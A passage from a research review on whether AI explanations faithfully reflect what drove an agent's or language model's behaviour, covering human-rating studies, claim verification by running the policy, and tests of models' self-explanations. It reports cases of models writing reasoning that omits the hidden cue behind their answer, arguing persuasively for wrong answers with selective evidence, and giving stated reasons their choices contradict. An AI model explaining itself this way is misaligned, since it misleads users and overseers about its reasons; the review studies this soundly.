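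But the appendix attaches the same three numbers to different comparisons. There, 14.2 is against no explanation, 18.1 against raw records and 4.0 against the template. If people with no explanation were right half the time, the two versions would imply these rates of correct prediction:

| Explanation | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| None (assumed) | 50% | 50% |
| Tree-based | 80% | 93% |
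| Raw records | 22% | 44% |
| Template | 18% | 78% |

So raw-record explanations either did serious harm or made little difference. Zhang and colleagues don't report a direct test of raw-record explanations against no explanation. The standard errors slightly favour the appendix. Participants made a prediction without an explanation before each one with an explanation, so the comparison with no explanation had the most data and should have the smallest standard error. The smallest standard error is the one for the 14.2. Harm is still plausible, because someone who reads that an exploring engineer is looking for rubble has a reason to predict the wrong move.

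Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the tree-based explanations were as good as the expert's, because the difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.455). Only 16 pairs of predictions differed, and that p-value corresponds to 10 favoring one kind of explanation and 6 the other. Sixteen pairs are too few to show that the two kinds are equally good.

### What participants preferred

In the other task, participants rated which of two explanations was more helpful for understanding the agent's action. This time the animation also showed what the agent did next, so they could check the explanations against it.

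Participants strongly preferred the tree-based explanations to the template. But in 81 comparisons, they did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to the raw-record ones, which had led to much worse predictions. They also preferred the expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, although the expert's had not led to significantly better predictions.

Some participants said in interviews that they knew a raw-record explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but still rated it as equal or better because it could have been right for an agent with a different strategy. Similarly, "it went to recharge" could explain why another vacuum went home, even if it isn't why this one did. So we can't tell from a rating whether a reader believes the explanation or only thinks it makes sense.

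### Did anyone spot the hallucinations?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that "Humans cannot reliably detect hallucinations." Their evidence is that participants were not significantly more likely to mark an error when an explanation contained a hallucination. The odds ratio was 1.62, where 1 would mean that the marks were unrelated to the hallucinations. With a standard error of 0.942 on the log scale, the 95 percent interval is

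exp(0.482 ± 1.96 × 0.942), or about 0.26 to 10.3

If participants wrongly marked 20 percent of the explanations without hallucinations, an odds ratio of 1.62 would mean that they marked 29 percent of the explanations with hallucinations. The interval around that ratio corresponds to anything from 6 to 72 percent. The study therefore did not find that participants could detect hallucinations, but it was too small to rule out that they could do so fairly well.

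The marks also didn't mean the same thing in both tasks. Participants were supposed to mark only incorrect facts in the prediction task, but in the preference task they also marked faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues combined the marks from both tasks, so they may have counted a correct objection to a false reason as a false alarm. Invented facts should also be easier to catch than false reasons. The animation shows whether there is rubble in room (2, 2), but not whether the engineer moved because of it.

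Zhang and colleagues recommend preventing hallucinations instead of relying on readers to find them. This is good advice even at the favourable end of the interval, because readers would still miss more than a quarter of them.

### Arguments for wrong answers

Larger studies have tested whether a written reason can make people believe a wrong answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told language models to argue for the second-best answer to 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense. Online workers rated how convincing the answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's arguments, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

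The ratings differed a lot before anyone had read an argument, so GPT-4's larger gain doesn't show that it was more persuasive. Some of the "wrong" answers were also defensible, such as the answer that a government sometimes has too much "trouble". More worryingly, the workers rated GPT-4's arguments 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. An argument can contain only true statements and still support a wrong answer by leaving out the evidence against it. Another model checked GPT-4's arguments for persuasion techniques and found selective evidence in 79 percent of them.

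In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated both correct and wrong answers, so we can see whether arguments made them harder to tell apart. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer to 100 questions, and people gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, again from 1 to 5:

| Argument shown | Social questions, correct | Social questions, wrong | General questions, correct | General questions, wrong |
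|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers and lowered those of correct ones, narrowing the gap between them by more than 40 percent. Palta and colleagues suggest that when a text argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers may see it as only plausible. The ratings without an argument came from an earlier study, so differences between the raters could explain some of the change. But wrong answers also scored about a point higher with an argument for them than with one against them, and both sets of ratings in that comparison came from the same study.

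Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, varied the style of the explanations that accompanied wrong answers. Over 200 people reported almost the same trust in these explanations as in ordinary explanations of correct answers. The most misleading explanations resembled expert advice, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and a kind of reasoning suited to the subject. People were more easily misled on harder tasks, and in medicine and business than in mathematics and law.

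*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites all three studies as evidence that people find models' self-explanations persuasive even when the models are wrong. This overstates what the studies tested, because the researchers in those studies told the models which answer to argue for or how to present a wrong one. The results show that language models can write persuasive false explanations, but not how often they do so without such instructions.

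In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants judged whether a model's answer was correct without any way to check it, which is closer to ordinary use. Reasoning texts, summaries of them and post hoc explanations could all make wrong answers harder to detect. Explanations that gave points both for and against the answer produced the least false trust, and participants who saw these remained good at detecting wrong answers.

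This seems to conflict with Palta and colleagues' results, where raters still scored correct and wrong answers closer together when shown both arguments than when shown none. But they were scoring plausibility on a scale, and arguments on both sides may push people towards the middle. Palod and colleagues asked whether the answer was correct, which is closer to the decision a user has to make.

An explainer for the vacuum could also present both sides by writing, "The bin was full, which would explain the trip. But the battery was also low on every earlier trip with a full bin, so the log can't show which one mattered." This would help only if the explainer had identified the evidence against its own account.

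In all of these studies, readers could use their own knowledge to judge the answer. Common sense is less useful for judging explanations of agents, because readers can use it to think of a good reason for a vacuum to go home, but that may not be the reason this one did.

### Following a written chain of reasoning

Some agents write out their reasoning before they act. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, they counted the deleted one as an influence.

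Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. For each, they picked which of four earlier sentences had influenced a given sentence, with the start of the rewritten version as a hint. In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might well pick the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres.

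On average, participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 percent. Those who took longer did no better. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, which happened on 25 questions, they were right on only 10. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1's texts (38 percent) than with Qwen3's (21 percent).

The example also shows a weakness in the test. The 60 metres appear in the problem as well, so the model could still find the number after the sentence was deleted. Deleting either source alone may change nothing, just as charging the battery doesn't stop a vacuum with a full bin from going home. The test can therefore count a sentence as irrelevant although the model used it, so some of the participants' "mistakes" may have been reasonable. Even so, they were poor at predicting when a deletion would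 change what the model wrote, and a reader would need to predict this correctly to use the text as an explanation.

### What a high rating can't show

Ratings help identify faithful explanations only if readers rate false explanations lower than true ones. Suppose 30 percent of an explainer's explanations are false, and readers give high ratings to 90 percent of the true ones and 85 percent of the false ones. Keeping only the highly rated explanations would then reduce the share that are false from 30 percent to just 29 percent.

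Readers can rate texts very differently even when the texts are about equally reliable. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026), 15 researchers in computing or healthcare rated reasoning texts for medical calculations. They found the steps much less clear in texts by the model GPT-OSS than in texts by another model, DAPO. But when five models answered questions using these texts, they were right 39 percent of the time with GPT-OSS's and 38 percent with DAPO's. Across the study's four sets of texts, ratings tracked how often the models agreed with one another more closely than how often they were right, though this pattern is tentative with so few sets. The shared texts sometimes led the models to the same wrong answer.

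Raters with more expertise would solve part of the problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may recognise flawed reasoning in a diagnosis that a layperson finds convincing. But raters can't tell what an agent responded to just from knowing the subject. Even the experts who had trained such agents accepted nearly all of SySLLM's claims about the random agent.

Ratings are still worth collecting, because an explanation has to be clear enough for people to use. But a developer choosing between two explainers should also test how well each helps readers predict the agent.

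## Checking each claim by running the agent

A system with a working copy of the agent's policy can test an explanation by running the agent before anyone reads the text, which readers can't do themselves. Kim and colleagues built one such system, Faithful Agentic XAI, or FAX. (XAI is short for explainable AI, and "agentic" means that a language model decides which tools to use.) FAX drafts an explanation, then tries to prove its claims wrong by running the agent in changed situations. AXIS also runs simulations, but it uses them to write its explanation and doesn't check the finished text.

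Researchers tested explanations this way before language models wrote them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that seem to matter to a network playing an Atari game. People had used these maps to support claims about what the networks were doing, many of them subjective or impossible to refute. The researchers tested some of the claims on changed versions of the games and concluded that the maps are better for exploring a network's behaviour than for explaining it. FAX similarly uses its own less reliable tools as a source of ideas to test.

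### From a draft to tested claims

FAX has four tools for examining an agent that plays Crafter:

- State Editing changes chosen features of the game state and returns the policy's action in the edited state.
- MACE searches for a small change that would make the policy act differently, and runs the policy to confirm it.
- SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to the action.
- HIGHLIGHTS picks out the five most important moments of the episode.

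Kim and colleagues call the first two "inherently faithful" because they report what the policy did when it ran. The claim "in the edited state s′, the policy takes action a" is true exactly when a = π(s′), so it requires no estimation. SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS can reveal broader patterns, but their estimates may be wrong about the policy.

The language model first chooses some tools, reads their results and writes a draft. It then checks the draft in four steps:

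1. It splits the draft into claims small enough to test separately.
2. It traces the support for each claim, which may be a run of the policy, an estimate from SHAP or only the model's general knowledge. It also checks the claim against the current state, for example whether a supposedly missing resource really is missing.
3. It plans a test for each doubtful claim and specifies which result would count against it.
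4. It runs the test, using at most three tool calls per claim, and marks the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.

The final answer should keep corroborated claims, drop or rewrite refuted ones, and either leave out inconclusive ones or present them as uncertain. But one language model splits the draft, judges the tests and writes the answer, and an error at any of these steps can leave a false claim in the answer. Kim and colleagues score only the final answers, so we don't know how often the verdicts on single claims were right.

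### Was the agent after iron?

In Crafter, an agent needs wood, stone and a nearby table to make a stone pickaxe, and it needs a stone pickaxe to collect iron (*Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, 2023). A language model with knowledge of the game may therefore write that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. That is a sensible guess even if none of the tools produced evidence for it.

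If iron drove the choice, removing the iron-related features from the state should change the action. FAX makes that edit and runs the policy. It marks the claim as refuted if the agent still makes the pickaxe, corroborated if the agent does something else, and inconclusive if the edit fails or the result is ambiguous.

The edit has to remove every sign of iron, because an agent may find the same information in two places. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports this problem with agents that operate web pages. When the researchers corrupted the list of available actions, the agent still chose the same element if that element also appeared in its history. A checker that edited only the list might wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the list.

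A claim's meaning may still be unclear after a clean test. An agent trained to find diamonds, which requires an iron pickaxe, may make a stone pickaxe whenever it has the materials, whether or not it sees iron. FAX would then correctly show that iron didn't trigger the action, even though the need for iron is part of why training favoured it. "It made a pickaxe because it saw iron" would be a clearer claim to test.

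### Three agents and ten questions

Kim and colleagues created CRAFTER-XAI-Bench to test FAX. They trained three neural networks to play Crafter with different rewards. The Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for achievements that lead to diamonds, the Item Hoarder gets extra reward for a larger inventory, and the Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Two of these agents can take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so an explainer can't identify the reason from knowledge of Crafter alone.

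The agents receive the game state as structured data instead of a picture, and State Editing can change 104 named features of it, such as nearby map tiles and the contents of the inventory. Each of the 41 scenarios combines an agent, a state and one of ten questions:

| Type | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 10 | Why does the model craft a pickaxe instead of a sword? |
| What if | 11 | Does the model change its action if its inventory is empty? |
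| Counterfactual | 10 | When will the model sleep? |
| Plan | 10 | What is the model's future plan? |

To measure faithfulness, a language model, the judge, draws five predictions from each explanation. Each prediction specifies an edit to the state and the action that should follow, and it counts as correct only if the policy takes exactly that action. Crafter has 17 actions, so random guesses would be right about 6 percent of the time. With three runs of every scenario, each method's faithfulness score is based on 615 predictions.

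### What verification added

Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model from 2025, wrote the explanations and also served as the judge. Kim and colleagues compared FAX with a plain language model and with two systems that use tools but don't verify their claims. One makes a single round of tool calls and then answers, and the other is FAX stopped after its draft. They also included a dashboard that shows the tools' output without a language model.

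| Method | Why | What if | Counterfactual | Plan | Average faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Plain language model | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| One round of tools | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX, draft only | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| FAX | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

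Access to tools alone barely raised the average score. The two systems with tools but no verification scored 0.17 and 0.18, compared with 0.14 for a model that saw only the state, the chosen action and the policy's scores for its top actions. Tools did help with what-if questions, probably because State Editing can answer some of those directly. Verification raised the average to 0.46 and helped with every type of question. Every method that used a language model scored between 0.97 and 0.99 for fluency, so fluency didn't show which explanations were more faithful.

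On why-questions, the dashboard scored 0.31, while the two systems that turned tool results into prose without checking the prose scored 0.08 and 0.13. The prose was much easier to read but a worse guide to the agent. This fits Kim and colleagues' concern that language models turn unreliable evidence into confident stories. But the evidence may also have differed, because the dashboard always shows all its results, while the language models choose which tools to use.

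FAX could have raised its score by making fewer or vaguer claims, but its explanations were rated as informative as the drafts (both 0.90), and the plain language model's were rated 0.85. These ratings are weaker evidence against that possibility than they appear, because the judge was told to rate how confident a reader would feel about predicting the agent, even if the explanation was wrong.

The checking uses many tokens. FAX used about 38,700 per question, 2.6 times as many as the draft-only version and 6.5 times as many as the system with one round of tools. Much of this total comes from resending the growing conversation to the model at every stage. Kim and colleagues don't report how long a user has to wait.

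### Running tests or just thinking again?

The improvement might have come from giving the model a second chance to think, so Kim and colleagues tested that separately. They took the 123 drafts from the FAX runs and had the model reflect on each one, deciding what to keep, revise or remove. It had no tools for this and no instruction to split the draft into claims. It then wrote a final answer as usual. The judge scored the results together with the original drafts and the FAX answers:

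| Version | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Draft | 0.18 |
| Draft after reflection | 0.18 |
| FAX | 0.40 |

Reflection made no difference on average, with a 95 percent interval of −0.05 to 0.05 for the change. FAX beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios and lost in 4. This is strong evidence that asking this model to reconsider its draft is no substitute for testing the draft, though a more capable model might notice more of its own unsupported claims.

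The experiment doesn't show which part of the checking matters, because reflection differed from verification in three ways: the model did not identify claims, examine the evidence for them or run new tests. Kim and colleagues didn't test a system that made the same number of edits without splitting the draft into claims, which might do as well as FAX. They also didn't test one that split the draft but ran no tests, which might do no better than reflection.

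### What 0.46 means

FAX scored 0.46 in the main test but 0.40 in this one, because the judge wrote different predictions from the same explanations. Reflection's 0.18 should therefore be compared with 0.40, and differences of a few hundredths in the main table mean very little.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the scoring with a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B. FAX still came first, but its score dropped to 0.28, and its lead over the draft-only version shrank from 0.29 to 0.12. The two judges agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. Both judges belong to the same family as the model that wrote the explanations, so we don't know how well people or a very different model could use these texts.

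A score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46 percent of the statements are true, because a true statement can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose an explanation correctly says that the agent made the pickaxe partly because it had stone in its inventory. The judge removes the stone and predicts that the agent will go left to collect more, but the agent goes right. The prediction fails because the judge had to name an exact action, which the explanation didn't specify. A false statement can also lead to a correct prediction, as "it went to recharge" did for the vacuum in the bedroom.

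The judge also derives its predictions from each explanation, so two explainers answering the same question are tested on different predictions, and one may get an easier set. This may particularly favor FAX. If its answer reports that the agent goes left without iron, the judge can choose that same edit, which FAX has already run, and predict "left". Kim and colleagues give such copied predictions less weight in their tests on tabular data, but they describe no such correction for Crafter. A fairer comparison would fix a set of edited states in advance and use it for every explainer, leaving out any state that an explainer had already tested.

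That fixed set would also provide the missing baseline, which is how well an observer does without an explanation. Such an observer could do better than 6 percent by guessing that the agent will repeat its last action, because many edits may have no effect.

### When general knowledge passes for faithfulness

Kim and colleagues also tested FAX on three classifiers, which aren't agents. One predicts whether someone has diabetes, another whether someone will reoffend, and the third whether someone is a good credit risk. Because each classifier has only two possible answers, a prediction about an edited case counts as correct if the classifier's probability moves in the predicted direction. Random explanations should score about 0.5. TalkToModel, in the table below, is an older conversational system for explaining such classifiers.

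The plain language model did best at first, although it had no tools for examining the classifiers. It knew that high glucose suggests diabetes and that prior crimes predict reoffending, and the classifiers had learned much the same. Kim and colleagues then removed each classifier's most important feature (glucose, the number of prior crimes or the size of the loan) and trained it again:

| Method | Average, original | Average, feature removed | Reoffending, original | Reoffending, feature removed |
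|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| TalkToModel | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| FAX, draft only | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| FAX | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Without the number of prior crimes, the plain model's score for reoffending fell from 0.78 to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. (The paper's text gives 0.54 here and 0.68 for the average, which would make the drop smaller.) Its earlier score had depended on the classifier using the feature anyone would expect. Similarly, GPT-4 looked accurate about the rescuing agent because the agent did what anyone would expect, and it failed when the agent explored instead.

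The pattern didn't hold for diabetes, where the plain model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 after the classifier lost the glucose feature. General knowledge about the remaining features was therefore still a good guide. Verification also added little in these tests. FAX scored 0.01 below its own drafts on the original classifiers and 0.04 above them on the new ones. Testing claims probably helps most when the system behaves in ways a language model wouldn't predict.

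### A checker that only reads

Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues use a simpler check in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (April 2026). One language model, the explainer, turns the output of a tool such as SHAP into prose. A second, the verifier, checks the prose against that output for errors such as swapped features, reversed effects, omissions and invented claims, then accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the explainer receives the reason and tries again. The five test cases include predicting incomes and classifying film reviews, but none involves an agent.

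The researchers themselves graded 940 explanations by gpt-oss-20b and found 209 of them faulty. Qwen3-30B, as verifier, rejected 182 of those 209 according to the paper's table, or 164 according to its text. It also rejected 18 of the 731 sound explanations. By the table's figures, if users saw only the explanations it accepted, the share of faulty ones would fall from 22 percent to under 4 percent.

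The results depend heavily on the choice of verifier. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rejected only 9 of the same 209 faulty explanations. Its verdicts were right 76 percent of the time, less than the 78 percent it would have reached by accepting every explanation.

In the retry test, the verifier eventually accepted revised versions of 63 of the 65 faulty explanations with most pairs of models. Some of the accepted versions may still be faulty, because each faulty revision gives the verifier another chance to miss a mistake. If a verifier misses 13 percent of faulty texts, its misses are independent, and the explainer writes three faulty versions in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.87³, or about 34 percent. Mermigkis and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about three minutes per explanation.

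In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) leave less to the verifier's judgement. A language model extracts the rank, direction and value of four features from each text, and an ordinary program compares them with the SHAP table. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful texts, meaning those that disagreed with the table, fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one rewrite and 3 after two. He and Martens assume that the table is right about the model, an assumption that Mermigkis and colleagues' verifier also requires.

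That assumption limits which errors either system can detect. Suppose our robot vacuum has 35 percent battery and goes home because its bin is full, but SHAP wrongly lists the battery as the main reason.

| Error in the explanation | Reading it against the SHAP table | Running the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the charge as 53 percent | Can catch it | Not needed, since the state shows the charge |
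| Leaves out a feature from the table | Can catch it | Has no claim to test |
| Gives the battery as the main reason | Accepts it, because it matches the table | Can refute it by charging the battery |

Reading an explanation against its evidence is good for catching mistakes made while turning that evidence into prose. This doesn't require a copy of the policy, so an accident investigator with only a log and a report could do it. Only new runs of the agent can reveal that the evidence is wrong about what the agent responds to. FAX does some of both, since its model compares each claim with the state and the existing tool results before planning a test.

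### What a passed test leaves open

Editing a state may produce one that the agent would never encounter. One of the benchmark's questions is whether the agent will make another wood pickaxe if the first disappears from its inventory. The state also includes the agent's past achievements, so deleting only the pickaxe leaves a record that the agent has made one. This combination may never have occurred in training, so we may learn little from the network's response about how the agent normally plays. Kim and colleagues recommend treating tests with impossible states as inconclusive, but this depends on the language model recognising that a state is impossible.

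State Editing also returns only the next action. An explainer might claim that the agent plans to collect stone, build a furnace and then look for iron. If the agent starts by collecting stone, the first part of the claim is correct, but the result doesn't test the rest. Confirming the whole plan would require running the game for longer.

As with AXIS, a single run isn't enough when the agent acts partly at random. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims about language models, which can behave differently when given the same prompt again. The researchers therefore measured how often a behaviour occurred before and after editing the prompt. They counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by at most 15. In one experiment, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model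 misstated the function's range.

The false claims in that study were hypotheses the investigator had considered promising before testing them. The researchers also warn that many of the full explanations written after such experiments are probably partly wrong or leave out important causes, so they don't use them as correct answers and rely only on the measured result of each edit.

In FAX, too, a claim can pass its test without fully explaining what the agent did. If the vacuum keeps cleaning when its bin is empty, FAX could mark "a full bin always sends it home" as corroborated, because FAX's three tool calls may not cover the last strip of floor, where a full bin doesn't send it home. FAX also doesn't test causes that the draft never mentions.

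Kim and colleagues therefore caution against treating "verified" as a guarantee. Users may not know what FAX has verified. In one example, when a user asks for a simple answer, FAX leaves out the details of its checks. A few words after each tested claim, such as "with the bin empty, it kept cleaning", would state the edit and the resulting action and show the reader how narrow the test was.

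## When a language model explains its own actions

FAX has to test a policy from outside, because the language model that writes the explanation didn't choose the action. Many agents are now language models, so the same model can choose an action and then explain it. But it generates the explanation word by word, like any other text, and the explanation need not be based on what caused the action.

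### Before the action and after it

Suppose a language model controls the robot vacuum. It reads the sensor values as text and writes the next action. It might write "the bin is full, so I should go home" before the action, or write only the action and give a reason when the owner asks.

A reason written first can influence the action, because the model reads its own text before it continues. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe this process as a loop. If Sₖ is the text so far and M is the model, then

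Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ adds the newly written token (a word or part of one) to the end. Only the text carries over from one step to the next. They compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add only one word each time. The person needs the words on the board to reach the solution, but the words may not describe how the person worked it out.

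Their mathematical example is a program that calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs the first five numbers to get the sixth:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

The list doesn't contain this rule, although the program used every number in it. The program could also store each number with 10 added (11, 11, 12, 15, 24) and subtract the 10 before each calculation, so anyone who read the list literally would get the wrong numbers. Written reasoning can likewise omit most of the model's computation, or the model can use the words in a way that differs from their English meaning.

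A reason written after an action can't have influenced it, so it is always a reconstruction, but the evidence for it may still exist. Levy and colleagues note that the model recreates its earlier internal states from the same text at every step, so an explanation could in principle draw on the states that produced the action. Whether it does is an empirical question. If the owner pastes the vacuum's log into a new conversation, the model doesn't recreate the same states, and it is in much the same position as any other reader of the log.

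### Hidden cues

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration that models leave out causes when they explain their answers. The researchers added a cue to a multiple-choice prompt, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The cue made the models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, and the models wrote step-by-step reasoning in favour of that answer without mentioning the pattern. Because the researchers had added the cue themselves, they knew that a complete explanation should have mentioned it.

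This kind of test works only on models whose answers are changed by the cue. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models increasingly resist such cues, so a model may pass for that reason, even if its explanations are no better. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested models that were using tools. One tool was described as "clearing internal buffers and restoring equilibrium" but had no effect on the task. The models' reports about their own internal state changed more after they called this tool than after they called a neutral one, and the description appeared to be the main cause. The reports described the models' condition rather than their reasons for an action, but the result suggests that an agent's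 account of itself can come from what it has just read.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues avoided relying on cues by testing whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. They gave 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. For six of the seven sets of questions, the similar question came from the same real data and differed from the original in at most two features. Five other language models, the predictors, then guessed the model's answer to the similar question twice, first without the explanation and then with it.

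For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5 percent of the time without the explanation and 82.05 percent with it. The normalised gain, or share of the possible improvement, is therefore

(0.8205 − 0.7250) ÷ (1 − 0.7250) = 0.347

The explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. The last column of this table gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading:

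| Model | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

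Explanations helped on average for every model, and the rate of highly misleading cases fell from about 15 percent for the smallest open models to about 7 percent for the frontier models of early 2026. The term "highly misleading" is a little too strong, because some predictors would have been wrong without the explanation too. A minority of the errors also occur because models answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78 percent, compared with 36 percent for the explanations.

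The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 43 percent on questions about diabetes and 6 percent on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, one mid-sized model, Gemma 3 12B, had a gain of −30 percent, so its explanations made the predictors worse.

Better predictors benefited less from the explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right 78 to 79 percent of the time without them and gained about 5 percentage points, while the three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12. The two stronger predictors also gained a smaller share of the possible improvement, a little under a quarter compared with about a third for the weaker ones. Current models may be better predictors still, so they could learn less from the same explanations than the 2026 gains suggest.

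The Qwen models expose both the reasoning they write before answering and the explanation meant for the user, so Mayne and colleagues could also compare the two. The explanations helped the predictors more. The reasoning was over five times as long on average, and the models had not been told to pick out the important factors in it. Text that is closer to the decision can therefore be less useful to a reader.

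### The car that swerved

One of the moral dilemmas concerns a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It can go straight into a barrier and kill the four people inside, or swerve and kill four people who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It explained that both options kill four people, and that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into a crossing. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders:

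| Version | Going straight kills | Swerving kills | The stated reason predicts | GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Four men | Four women | Straight | Straight |
| Swapped | Four women | Four men | Straight | Swerve |

The stated reason applies equally to both versions, so anybody who believed it would have predicted the second choice wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar reason. (The paper's main text attributes a phrase about "not taking active measures" to GPT-5.2, but in the printed transcripts the phrase is from Claude's answer.)

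The men die in both versions, which is some evidence that GPT-5.2 was sparing the women, but it is weaker than the evidence against the stated reason. Each model answered each version only once, and a model that picked at random would go straight in the first and swerve in the second a quarter of the time. Running both versions many times would show whether gender makes a consistent difference.

The example also doesn't show that models generally hide their biases. In the questions about income, highly misleading explanations were no more common when a person's race, sex or age changed than when it stayed the same. For breast cancer patients, they were 83 percent more common when the change involved radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use complicated, relevant features. That is plausible, though explanations could still have left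 out race or sex in some of the thousands of cases averaged.

### Does the model know something an outsider doesn't?

An explanation might help a predictor just by firmly supporting the first answer. Without explanations, the predictors often expected the answer to change when it didn't. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 18 percent when it was given explanations. Any text supporting the first answer might have produced some of this drop.

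Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
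| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than borrowed ones, and the differences are statistically reliable. But the borrowed explanations, which came from a model that had no part in the decision, still provided between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit.

Mayne and colleagues see the remaining difference as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, but one of their examples suggests that such access may not be needed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized her low salary for her age and education. When the researchers gave her a longer time at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude didn't, as their explanations implied. GPT-5.2 could have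 written its explanation without access to its earlier computation. If it had acquired a general belief in training that short tenure leads people to quit, that belief would shape both its answers and its explanations. The explanation would still be useful, but it would reflect that general belief rather than a memory of how the model made this decision.

In their July 2026 paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models lack access to the processes behind their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. The advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured counts against the strongest version of this claim, in which a model's own explanation would be no better than an outsider's. But that advantage could come from either access to the decision or shared beliefs. To distinguish between these, an experiment could give a model an unusual preference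 in one conversation only, then compare its explanation with one from a fresh copy that sees only the question and the answer. The copy would share the model's general beliefs but not the states behind that decision.

### Objections to the tests

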